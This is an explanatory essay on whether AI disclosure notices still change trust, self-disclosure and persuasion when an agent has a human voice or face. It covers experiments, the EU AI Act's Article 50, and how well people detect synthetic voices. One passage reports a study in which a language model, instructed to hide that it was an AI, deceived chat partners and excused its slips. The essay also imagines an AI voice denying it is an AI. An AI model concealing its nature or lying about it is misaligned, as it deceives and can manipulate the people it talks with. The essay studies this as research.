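# Does Telling People They Are Talking to an AI Still Work When It Has a Human Voice and Face?

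## The question and how experiments test it

An AI notice is a message telling a person that they are dealing with an AI, such as a sentence at the start of a phone call, a banner above a chat window or a badge beside a face on a screen. Lawmakers increasingly require such notices, as the European Union does in its AI Act. Meanwhile, developers have given their systems more and more humanlike cues, which are features that make a system seem human, such as a natural voice, hesitations, a face, a name or the word "I". An AI that speaks aloud, or appears with a face or body on a screen, in virtual reality or as a robot, is called an embodied agent. Psychologists, marketing researchers and political scientists have run experiments to test whether a notice still makes a difference when it comes from an embodied agent.

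Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, describe one such experiment, in which a Chinese truck-sharing platform used a voice chatbot to phone 11,000 drivers about loads. In one 52-second call transcribed in their online appendix, the chatbot opens with a synthetic hesitation ("Eh, that, uh…"), a greeting, and then "I am an AI customer service from Yunyou Logistics." The driver answers "Okay." When the chatbot asks about the run from Chengdu to Jiangmen, the driver confirms that they still do it and asks what the load pays. The chatbot says someone will discuss the price later, and the driver agrees.

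We can't tell from one transcript whether the conversation would have gone differently without the sentence about AI. The driver may not have taken that sentence in, because the Chinese phrase translated as "AI customer service" literally means "intelligent customer service", and the chatbot's next line begins "I am the dispatcher".

### Knowing and doing

A notice might work in two senses when the AI has a humanlike voice. The person might still know, a minute into the call, that a machine is talking, and that knowledge might change whether they hang up, hold something back, or doubt the advice. A person can know they are talking to a machine and still act as they would with a human.

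*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people are told it is an AI. UK adults chatted by text with a chatbot instructed to win them over to a particular policy. One group saw a card before the chat, and a banner throughout it, stating that their partner was an AI. A control group saw neither. Afterwards, 97.8% of the people who got the notice remembered it. Their support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 points in the control group, so the notice made no practical difference to how much the chatbot persuaded them.

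Part of the reason is that between 98 and 99% of people in every group, including the control group, said they had been talking to an AI, so the notice gave almost nobody new information. Suppose, for illustration, that believing your partner is an AI rather than a human reduces persuasion by 5 points. A notice that raises the share of people who believe this from 98% to 99% would then reduce average persuasion by 0.05 points, which is too small for an experiment to detect. If instead half the people who receive a phone call would think they were talking to a human without the notice, and the notice corrects all of them, average persuasion would fall by 2.5 points.

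So a null result from a text chatbot may not carry over to voices and faces, where a notice may give people more new information. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) contains live calls between people and AI agents with a face and a voice. Afterwards, the researchers revealed that the other party was an AI and asked people how long they had taken to realise. Some said they had known within half a minute, and others said they had never noticed. According to *Disclosure By Design* (2026), companies increasingly use AI in telephone calls and messaging services, where people have historically expected a human.

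The arithmetic above assumes that a notice works only by informing people, which is probably too simple. In *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025), 160 Europeans ordered fast food through a text chatbot that opened either with "I am here to guide you through your choice" or with the same line plus "I am a chatbot". The extra words lowered trust in the firm from 5.26 to 4.81 on a seven-point scale. De Cicco and colleagues report that this happened even when people already knew they were dealing with a machine, so a notice can also work by reminding people of what they know. People may also know that a machine is talking and act no differently, because a good argument is good whoever makes it or because they respond to voices and faces out of social habit.

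### Trust, self-disclosure and persuasion

Most experiments measure at least one of three outcomes, of which trust is the hardest to define. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, a review of 162 studies, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) define trust as people's willingness to be vulnerable to a partner they cannot monitor. They distinguish the trust people report (subjective trust) from the risks people take (behavioural trust).

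Researchers usually measure reported trust with rating scales. De Cicco and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "The retailer is trustworthy". Other researchers ask about the chatbot instead, and people can lose trust in a company while still trusting its chatbot.

Money games measure trust by how much people risk. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave participants 100 points, with real incentives attached, and let them decide how many to entrust to the chatbot they had just talked to. In the standard version of this game, the points sent are multiplied and the partner chooses how many to return, so the sender gains only if the partner returns more than was sent.

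Researchers can also watch whether people follow advice. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnose some symptoms, hear an AI confirm or contradict the diagnosis in a humanlike or machine-like voice, and then keep or revise it.

These measures do not always give the same result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people chatted with an AI that tended to flatter and agree with them. A banner warning of this tendency lowered trust ratings slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how far people took the AI's advice. Ratings with a plain AI notice did not differ from ratings with no label. A study that used only ratings would have overstated how much the stronger warning protected people.

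Self-disclosure is what a person reveals about themselves, such as their health, money, feelings or location. (Researchers often call the AI notice "disclosure" too.) A simple way to measure self-disclosure is to count what people reveal. In *It doesn't matter what you are!*, von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) had a virtual woman on a screen ask people which of their characteristics they were proudest of, and counted how many they named. She also asked about the biggest disappointment of their lives. Two coders classed each reply as no real answer, a disappointment without lasting effect, or one that had a lasting effect on the person's private or working life. Their agreement was well above chance (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). Self-disclosure need not be intimate. In another of the truck calls, a driver tells the chatbot the truck's location, destination and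 arrival time, and that it is loaded.

To measure persuasion, researchers ask participants for their opinion before and after the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about one randomly chosen policy using three sliders from 0 to 100, averaged the answers, and took the change in that average as the persuasive effect. Some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice, but this happens equally with and without a notice, so comparing the groups removes it.

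### The two-by-two experiment

Whether humanlike cues weaken a notice is a question about two things at once, and the natural way to answer it is to vary both. Researchers assign people at random to one of four groups, which differ in whether they get an AI notice and in whether the system is plain or humanlike. Everything else stays the same. The results then go into two formulas:

notice effect = outcome with notice − outcome without notice

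interaction = notice effect with humanlike cues − notice effect without humanlike cues

Here are some invented trust scores on a 0–100 scale:

| | Plain system | Humanlike system |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 60 | 66 |
| Notice | 50 | 64 |
| Notice effect | −10 | −2 |

Telling people they are talking to an AI lowers their trust by 10 points with a plain system and by 2 points with a humanlike one. The interaction is −2 − (−10) = +8, so humanlike cues cancel 8 points of the 10-point drop.

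If the 64 were 56 instead, the notice would lower trust by 10 points in both columns, and the interaction would be zero. The humanlike system would still earn 6 points more trust than the plain one when both carry a notice, even though the notice works equally well on both. Comparing the two systems with notices therefore shows the effect of the voice but not whether the notice still works. Comparing the humanlike system with a notice (64 in the original example) to the plain system without one (60) is equally misleading, because both the voice and the notice differ.

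Another mistake is to conclude that the humanlike cues changed the notice's effect because that effect was significant for the plain system but not for the humanlike one. The two effects might be nearly the same size and fall on either side of the significance threshold by chance. Showing that the cues changed the effect requires a direct test of the interaction.

De Cicco and colleagues ran that test in their second study, with 231 people and the same kind of food-ordering chatbot. The humanlike version used emojis, animated pictures, the customer's name and more informal language. Without those cues, the notice lowered trust in the firm from 5.35 to 4.23 on a seven-point scale, a change of −1.12. With them, trust went from 5.03 to 5.23, a change of +0.20. The interaction is therefore +1.32, which is large and highly significant, but it comes from groups of 51 to 62 people with an average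 age of about 22, who were typing rather than talking.

### When a study finds no difference

Many of the results on AI notices are findings of "no significant difference". A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the true effect were zero. Data can be unsurprising because the effect is zero, or because the study had too few people to detect a real effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) found the phrase "no effect" in 108 articles in one journal, and almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result.

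Von der Pütten and colleagues told 41 people that a virtual woman was a software program and 42 that she copied the movements of another participant in the next room. Fourteen measures showed no significant difference between the groups. They acknowledged that one cannot strictly verify a null hypothesis, but interpreted the results as suggesting that it makes no difference whether people believe they face a person or a machine. By Lakens's figures, if the true difference is zero, a study needs 49 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference as large as 0.6 standard deviations, and 429 in each group for a difference of 0.2. With about 41 per group, the experiment could have missed differences that most people would think important.

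An equivalence test deals with this by asking for positive evidence that an effect is small. Before collecting data, the researchers name the smallest effect they would care about, in either direction. They then test whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were at least that large in the negative direction, and do the same for the positive direction. If both tests come out significant, they can conclude that the true effect lies between the two bounds. There is a shortcut: at the usual 5% level, the test succeeds exactly when the 90% confidence interval sits entirely inside the bounds. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests uses up 5%.)

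Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their bounds at ±3.7 points of opinion change. Their estimate of the notice effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. (It differs a little from the raw gap of half a point because their statistical model allowed for which policy each person drew.) The width of the interval implies a standard error, the typical size of chance fluctuation in the estimate, of about 1.23 points. The two tests are then

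(0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 ≈ 3.1

(0.06 − 3.7) / 1.23 ≈ −3.0

Both lie well beyond the threshold of about 1.65, so the test succeeds.

The test's bounds are a matter of judgment, and here they are fairly generous. By itself, the test excludes only reductions larger than 3.7 points, which is nearly 30% of the 12.6 points by which the chatbot moved people without a notice. The interval is more informative because it makes a reduction of more than about 2 points, or 16% of the influence, unlikely.

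With a tenth of the participants, the same estimate would have had an interval from about −6 to +6. The result would still have been non-significant, but the equivalence test would have failed. Lakens calls this outcome undetermined, and the term fits many published null results. Zhou and colleagues pooled comparisons of human and artificial partners and found no significant difference in subjective trust or self-disclosure. They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for no difference, and found that this evidence was strong for self-disclosure but ambiguous for subjective trust.

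### Why crossed experiments are scarce

Most studies vary either the notice or the cues, but not both. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, a meta-analysis of 142 papers on text chatbots with 41,642 participants, finds that humanlike cues have a small positive effect on how people respond. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told all 2,400 of their participants, in six countries, that they were chatting with an AI, and varied only how human it seemed. The most humanlike version earned no more points in the money game than the least humanlike, and an equivalence test ruled out differences larger than 0.2 standard deviations. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) crossed three kinds of humanlike cue and found that they made the AI seem more human without significantly changing trust. In the table above, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cover only the row with a notice,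 while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who used one chatbot and varied the notice, cover only one column. Neither study can show whether the effect of a notice depends on how human the AI seems, and combining them does not help, because they differ in task, population and outcome.

One reason for the scarcity is that these experiments need many participants. An interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on half the sample, so its standard error is twice that of the overall notice effect in the same experiment. Measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many people. A result of "no significant interaction" is therefore often close to worthless as evidence that there is none. The experiment with the virtual woman found no significant interaction, but the 90% interval around an interaction in that experiment works out at roughly 0.7 standard deviations either side of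 the estimate.

Another limitation of that experiment is that it compared people who were told "this is software" with people who were told "this is a person". A law requiring a notice would instead affect people who are currently told nothing, and they may already have guessed. The truck-driver experiment is closer to the comparison we need. Its six groups include all four cells of the table, and it used a real voice on a real phone line with drivers who had loads to win or lose.

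## What the EU rule requires and what it expects a notice to do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required an AI notice in most conversations between people and AI systems, typed or spoken. If the truck-sharing platform made its calls in the EU today, it would have to include the sentence about AI.

The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or uses it under its own name. Under paragraph 1 on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". Under paragraph 5, people must get this information no later than their first interaction, in a "clear and distinguishable manner", and in line with the accessibility rules that protect people with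 disabilities.

Paragraph 1 has two exceptions. Providers need not tell people they are dealing with an AI when this is already obvious (the obviousness exception), or when the law authorises the system to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The second exception allows police to use an undercover AI agent that passes as human, but it does not cover an AI hotline on which the public reports crimes.

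Most of the practical detail is in the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means, but regulators and companies will probably use the Guidelines as a starting point.

When the Commission published the Guidelines on 20 July 2026, it had approved only their content. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), it promised to adopt them formally once all the translations were ready and said they would apply only from then. Its download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now offers 23 language versions and describes the Guidelines as adopted. The Commission last updated that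 page on 5 November 2026, which would fit a formal adoption on that day, but the page has no adoption date or reference to the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its legal acts. Article 50 itself has applied since August either way.

### Who owes the notice to whom

If a clinic rents a phone agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and must build the notice into the agent. The clinic is a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority. If the clinic retrained the agent and put its own name on it, the clinic would become a provider too.

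The notice must go to everyone the system talks to, including people who never chose to use it. The European Commission applies this to AI agents that run errands, so an agent that phones a restaurant to book a table must tell whoever answers that it is an AI and whom it is calling for. Article 50 does not require an intent notice, which would disclose what the system has been set up to achieve, for instance that it is trying to change the listener's mind.

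The word "directly" excludes cases where a call-centre worker reads out an AI's suggestions, because the customer is then talking to a human. A company doesn't qualify for this exclusion just by keeping a human on hand who could step in.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure, so one with a turnover of €8 million could pay at most €240,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office enforces the rule when one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine.

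According to the European Commission, researchers studying whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human do not have to give the notice if the system exists only for research. A separate exemption covers product testing before launch, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company that withheld the notice from some of its customers to see what happened would therefore probably break the law. This makes an experiment like the one with the truck drivers, in which some real customers heard no notice, hard to repeat in the EU.

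### When a talking avatar is also a deepfake

An agent with a face may also fall under Article 50(4), which requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio or video, made or altered by AI, that resembles existing people, things, places or events and that someone would wrongly take to be genuine or true.

The European Commission reads "existing persons" to include any simulated person who could plausibly exist, not only real individuals such as a politician whose face someone has copied. It names realistic AI-generated human avatars among its examples of "persons". A lifelike face that belongs to nobody can therefore be a deepfake if people would take it for a real person in the setting where they see it, whereas a talking mouse in a cheese advertisement is not a deepfake.

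A court might not agree with the European Commission. The Commission's *Recital 134* page gives the lawmakers' explanation of the rule, which describes content that "appreciably resembles existing persons", and an invented face resembles no one in particular. On the Commission's reading, though, the rule covers many of the faces in this field.

Both rules can apply to the same product. If a bank rents a realistic talking avatar, the software company must build in the AI notice, and the bank must label the face and voice as artificial, visibly or audibly, so that customers need no special tool to find out. The deepfake rule is also stricter, because it can require a label even if the content would fool only part of the foreseeable audience, such as children or elderly people. Under Article 50(1), the provider may go by what an average member of the audience would find obvious. People who generate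 deepfakes for purely personal purposes do not have to label them.

### What counts as a notice when there is a voice or a face

Article 50 does not prescribe any wording for the notice. The European Commission thinks a single prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases. The notice must be "clear", meaning noticeable and easy to understand, and "distinguishable", meaning it stands apart from the information around it.

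For phone calls and voice assistants, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". Although this is one technique among several, a phone system has little choice in practice, because the notice must be explicit and the Commission considers distinctive tones insufficient on their own. If the agent has a face, the provider can combine speech with a banner, a lasting badge or a coloured frame around the picture.

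The Commission also lists what does not suffice when used alone:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions;
- a watermark that only a machine can read;
- a vague label such as "assistant";
- a technical remark that the system "uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind most chatbots);
- a humanlike representation that may mislead people.

The last item means that a smiling face with a first name cannot itself serve as the notice, though the provider may keep the face. Article 50(1) also allows the provider to make the voice as warm and hesitant as it likes, provided that it adds an adequate notice. The rule therefore relies on a sentence to counteract whatever the voice and face suggest.

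The truck chatbot's opening line would probably pass in its English translation, but the literal Chinese is closer to the vague labels on the Commission's list.

In riskier settings, a single notice is unlikely to be enough, and the Commission expects reminders. These settings include systems that deal with children, elderly people or people with disabilities; long conversations with someone in distress; immersive environments; and AI companions to which people may become attached. They also include complaint handling and advice on money, insurance, law or health, because people who are misled there have more to lose. The Commission sets no interval for the reminders, whereas some US and Chinese rules on companions do. For long phone conversations, it identifies interruptions and changes in the system's role as times to repeat the notice. For example, an agent that starts by booking an appointment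 and moves on to discussing symptoms should probably say again that it is an AI.

In every setting, the system must also answer truthfully when someone asks what it is, and tell people it is an AI when the conversation suggests they are confused about this. This could matter a lot for voice systems, because a person who missed the opening notice can ask at any point. But a convincing voice gives people less reason to ask.

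The Commission also warns that too many notices can cause "banner blindness", where people ignore messages they see all the time. It asks for notices in proportion to the risk.

### The obviousness exception, step by step

A provider that relies on the obviousness exception gives no notice, so the European Commission wants the exception read narrowly and expects the provider to be able to show that it qualifies. The provider first identifies its audience, which includes the people it is targeting and anyone else who can foreseeably come across the system. If the general public can easily access the system, the audience is the general public.

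Next, the provider imagines an average member of that audience who is, in the Act's words, "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This standard comes from EU consumer law and varies with the audience. Professional programmers count as better informed than a group that includes children or people with little experience of AI.

The provider then asks whether it would be obvious to this imagined person, in the actual circumstances, that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission's standard is that there must be "almost no doubt left". People who have heard of chatbots may still fail to recognise one, so general awareness of chatbots is not enough. A robotic voice counts towards obviousness, while a human-sounding voice, a profile picture of a human and the ability to hold a highly personalised conversation count against it. For a physical robot, visible mechanical parts count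 towards obviousness and a faithful imitation of a living creature counts against it.

A health insurer's phone agent with a natural voice plainly does not qualify for the exception. Its audience is anyone with a policy, including many people who are old or ill. An average caller sees nothing, hears what sounds like a person, and probably expected one. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about realistic avatars and voices in virtual reality, and about a robotic pet that closely resembles the real animal. It accepts the exception for a coding assistant that only professional developers can use, and for AI characters in a single-player video game where players know that nobody else can take part.

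Even when the exception applies, consumer law may require a company to tell customers, before they sign a contract, that a service runs on AI.

The Commission doesn't say what share of people must recognise an AI for it to count as obvious, and it doesn't ask providers to measure this. Under the Guidelines, even a text chatbot that nearly everyone recognises, like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, would need a notice on an ordinary website, because the public would use it. The rule matters more for embodied agents, which people may mistake for humans.

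### What the notice is for

In paragraph 28 of the Guidelines, the European Commission gives three purposes for the notice. It should help people make informed decisions about what the system tells them, avoid relying on it too much, and calibrate their trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

The Commission attributes these purposes to Recital 132, one of the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law in which the lawmakers give their reasons. But the recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 132*, mentions none of the three. The lawmakers wrote of "specific risks of impersonation or deception" and concluded that people should be told when they are interacting with an AI, without mentioning trust or reliance.

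If the aim is to prevent deception, a notice works when people end up knowing that they are talking to a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice achieved this, although their chatbot was just as persuasive with the notice as without it. On the European Commission's account, the notice must also lead people to use the system more wisely. In paragraph 28, the Commission supports the claim that knowing has this effect only by pointing to the recital. On its policy page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, it predicts that knowing "will help" people to calibrate their trust.

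Calibration is also harder to achieve than a drop in trust. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Someone who accepts every answer also gets 80 right. Suppose a notice then makes them reject 20 of the answers and use their own judgment, which is right half the time. If they reject answers indiscriminately, they lose about 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. They keep 64 right answers and add 10 of their own, for a total of 74. If they reject 15 wrong answers and only 5 right ones, they keep 75 and add 10, for a total of 85.

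Both people trust the AI less and rely less on its mistakes, but only the second person benefits from the notice. A notice is the same before a good answer as before a bad one, so people can't use it alone to decide which answers to reject. It could still help if it prompted them to check the answers, or if they already knew which mistakes AI systems tend to make.

### The chain of assumptions

For the notice to achieve what the Commission hopes, five things have to happen:

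1. **People notice it.** A badge stays on the screen, but a spoken sentence is gone in two seconds, often while the listener is still working out who is calling.
2. **They understand it.** "AI" has to mean to them that no human is speaking, and not, say, that a human is using clever software.
3. **They believe it.** With a plain text chatbot there is little reason for doubt. With a natural voice, everything the person hears seems to contradict the notice.
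4. **It changes their trust in the right direction.** They become more careful where the system is unreliable, without rejecting good advice. They might also react by trusting it exactly as before, or by trusting it more because the company seems honest.
5. **It lasts.** The knowledge has to be active when the person decides whether to buy, confide or agree, which may be an hour after the notice or several weeks into a relationship with a companion.

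If each of the five links lost 10% of the people who reached it, only about 59% (0.9⁵) would get through all five. The 10% is invented, and real links will differ, but a notice can leave a large minority unaffected even when nearly everyone is aware of it.

People who already know that they are talking to a machine don't need the first three links, except as a reminder.

The legal duty covers only part of the chain. Article 50(5) and the Guidelines hold providers to the first two links by requiring a notice to be noticeable and easy to understand, and the reminders address the fifth. No provision requires people to believe the notice or to act more wisely because of it. A provider could therefore comply in full, with a clear sentence at the start of every call, while its customers still trusted the voice as much as they would a person. Whether the middle links hold is a psychological question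 that only experiments can answer.

The European Commission also points out that a system can satisfy Article 50 and still fall under Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI, including some forms of manipulation that cause significant harm. An agent that says it is an AI at the start of every call could still be illegal if it manipulates a lonely customer into ruinous purchases.

The European Commission's *Recital 29* page, which gives the lawmakers' reasons for that ban, says that people who are aware of a manipulative technique "can still be deceived" or may be unable to resist it. This doesn't contradict Article 50, because knowing about a technique is different from knowing that a machine is using it. But it does cast doubt on the fourth link, especially for embodied agents. The lawmakers give virtual reality as an example of a technology that could make such manipulation easier, because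 it allows more control over what a person sees and hears.

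## Whether people notice the notice and believe it

A notice can remind people who already know they are talking to an AI, but otherwise it only helps those who would have mistaken the AI for a human. The share of people who would make that mistake depends on the system, and may be about half for the newest voices and faces.

### Telling a machine by ear and by eye

People used to be fairly good at telling real recorded voices from synthetic ones. In an experiment that *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reviews, 529 English- and Mandarin-speaking listeners were right 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Playing them examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). In a later experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers, listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time,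 and on about 80% of trials they took a clone and its original for the same person.

How accurately people detect voice deepfakes depends heavily on the software used to make them. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* Five reported accuracy between 60 and 80%, but the largest, with 3,002 people, reported only 50 to 60%. The choice of synthesis method alone could shift average accuracy by up to 20 points.

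The clues that people listen for can also mislead them. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), two men and two commercial AI voices read the same four scam-call scripts, which included "uh"s, pauses and repetitions. The 22 listeners classified only 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, often with some confidence. With only four voices, the study doesn't show how well people do in general. But listeners cited pauses and filler words as signs of a human, and a developer can now type those into a script, as the truck-sharing platform apparently did with its "Eh, that, uh…".

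In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine voice systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 20 to 60 seconds. They then asked 397 people whether the second speaker in each recording was human. Across 2,968 judgments, people took the nine systems for human between 7 and 31% of the time, and real speakers for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems gave sensible answers and pronounced words well, but their rhythm was rigid, they rarely hesitated and they showed little emotion. Scripted dialogues read by a speech synthesiser passed for human more often than most of the nine systems did.

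Li and colleagues collected those judgments up to September 2025, and systems have since become much better at conversation. In October 2026 Tavus, a company that makes video avatars, announced an avatar called Griffin that listens while it talks, nods along and sometimes interrupts. In one-minute live video calls, 48% of people thought it was a real person, according to Tavus' *Griffin*. Tavus did not tell them what they were talking to. According to 张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper, that was 26 of 54 people, compared with 2.4% for the company's previous system in the same test.

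With 54 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 61%. In Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth writes that Griffin "supposedly" passed a video Turing test, which would mean that people cannot tell it from a real person. Showing that would require knowing how often the same callers take a real person for real, and Li and colleagues' figures of 70 and 87% suggest that they would do so more than 48% of the time.

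For a notice, though, the 48% itself matters most, because if half of callers think they are talking to a human, a notice has far more mistaken people to correct than with the text chatbot, which nearly everyone recognised. The jump from 2.4% also shows how quickly the obviousness exception could stop applying. A provider might have argued that the old avatar was obviously a machine, but it could hardly say so about the new one. Tavus has so far given only a few trusted testers access to Griffin, because people could so easily mistake it for a human, and is building in a mandatory AI notice.

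Some years ago, people were already doing no better than chance at telling AI-generated photographs of faces from real ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that found this, in which viewers also rated the generated faces as more trustworthy. In another experiment, the people who made the most mistakes were also the most confident.

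Some groups need the notice more than others. Older listeners and non-native speakers are worse at spotting synthetic voices. In the spoken Turing test, people who were very familiar with AI judged 78.8% of the dialogues correctly, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. These experiments recruit people who are comfortable with online studies, so their results may well underestimate how often a synthetic voice would fool an elderly customer on the phone.

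### Having the clues without drawing the conclusion

These detection experiments also overstate how well people spot AI in another way, because participants are asked outright whether a voice or face is artificial, while someone answering the phone gets no such prompt.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without a notice. They were studying romance scams, in which criminals build a relationship over weeks before asking for money. They told volunteers they would get to know two people over WhatsApp, chatting with each for at least 15 minutes a day, and 22 volunteers completed the week. One partner was a human. The other was a language model instructed to hide that it was an AI, and software added typos and delays to its messages. The whole experiment was in text, with no calls, voice notes or video.

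The model made mistakes that could have revealed it was an AI, such as forgetting a participant's name and introducing itself a second time, but people accepted excuses like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." One participant became suspicious because the replies were so kind, and asked whether the partner was using AI to write them. The reply was that he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the model, compared with 18% for the human.

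The researchers then revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. About 11 would have been right by guessing.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, saying that people reinterpreted oddities they had previously explained away. I think the form of the question probably helped too, because it is easier to say which of two partners is the machine than to decide, unprompted, that a single partner is one. Either way, participants had the evidence for a week and used it only after someone told them there was an AI.

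That is encouraging for notices, since a single sentence did what a week of clues had not. But the researchers delivered that sentence after the chats were over, when the model could no longer explain it away. The study also had few participants, mostly from a university.

Something similar seems to happen with voices. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, played 20 clips to 47 people and asked them to mark the parts that sounded fake. They scored below chance on fully synthetic clips. The scoring makes this look worse than it was, because it checked each 0.2-second segment separately. A listener who rightly distrusted a ten-second clip but marked it only once got credit for only about half a second. The same listeners' ratings of how mechanical or expressive each voice sounded did vary with whether the clip was real, so they were hearing a difference even though they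 often failed to mark the speech as fake.

### Seeing a label and hearing a sentence

Researchers can use an eye tracker to check whether people look at a written label. Mitrevska and colleagues showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces with no label, a correct label or a false one, while recording their gaze and the electrical activity of their brains. Labelled faces drew a larger brain response within about a third of a second, whether or not the label was true. Viewers' eyes also stopped more often and for less time at each stop, but total viewing time did not increase. People noticed the label, and it took some of their attention from the face.

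Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label, because the face gives no reliable clue to its origin. Their own data cast some doubt on this. False labels produced a stronger response of the kind that accompanies a change of mind, and a label can clash with a face only if the viewer has some sense of where the face came from. The AI faces may have contained clues to their origin, since the researchers had selected ones that online raters consistently judged to be artificial.

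The wording of a label may affect how long people look at it. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 60 Chinese pupils aged 15 to 18 as they read social media posts. On posts with AI-generated pictures, the pupils looked longer at "Image is AI-generated" than at a longer label with an explanation of how the AI had learned and a warning to be careful. The study adjusted viewing time for the size of the area, which may count against a long label. On replies from AI accounts, the result went the other way, and pupils looked longer at a short label when hovering over it brought up an explanation. With about 20 pupils per group, neither result is firm, and we can learn little from teenagers reading posts about how a seven-year-old would understand a talking toy.

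A banner that stays on the screen gives people many chances to read it, and in the UK persuasion trial 97.8% of those shown one remembered it. But a one-off experiment can't show whether people who see dozens of AI banners a day stop noticing them, the "banner blindness" that the European Commission warns of.

Listeners can't go back to a spoken notice, as readers can with a written one. They hear it once, at the speaker's pace, and then have to attend to the next sentence. Anyone who misses it because they are crossing a road, are hard of hearing or took over the phone from a spouse can only get the information by asking.

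Distracted listeners may miss a notice even if they can still recognize a cloned voice. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge whether newsreaders' voices were real or cloned, in some cases while doing a light memory task, and the task did not generally make them worse. Watching related news footage while listening even made them better. But a listener can judge a voice from any part of a recording, so a two-second lapse in attention makes almost no difference, whereas the same lapse during the notice would make them miss all of it.

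Repeating the notice helps, but less when the same people miss it each time. Suppose one listener in five misses a spoken notice. If they all miss it by chance, a second notice leaves only 4% uninformed (0.2 × 0.2). But if half of them miss it because they hear badly or don't know the language well, that half will miss the second notice too, and about 11% of listeners will remain uninformed. A text message or a slower, plainer sentence would help those people more than a third notice.

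### Believing it over the voice

Listeners who notice the disclosure still have to believe it, even though the voice sounds human. This may be easier than it seems, because people have little reason to claim to be machines.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a caller's voice leaves a listener 90% sure that the caller is human, and then the caller says it is an AI. The listener assumes that an AI would always say this and that one human in 100 might, perhaps as a joke. Out of 1,000 calls with voices like this, 100 would come from AIs, which would all say it, and 900 from humans, 9 of whom would say it. The listener should now be 100/109, or about 92%, sure that the caller is an AI.

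Vague wording undoes most of that. If the notice uses a phrase like "intelligent customer service", the listener may think that one human agent in five would describe their department that way. The phrase would then occur in 180 of the 900 human calls as well as the 100 AI calls, so the listener should be only 100/280, or 36%, sure of talking to an AI. Noticing, understanding and believing are therefore not entirely separate, since people may "disbelieve" a notice simply because it is ambiguous.

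A denial does similar damage. Suppose the notice was clear, but the voice later insists that it is a real person, and the listener thinks only one AI in ten would lie about this. That leaves 10 AI calls for every 9 human ones, so the odds that the voice is an AI are roughly even again. People don't calculate like this, but their beliefs should shift in the same direction. A clear notice can still work when the voice sounds human, but it can fail if the voice contradicts it.

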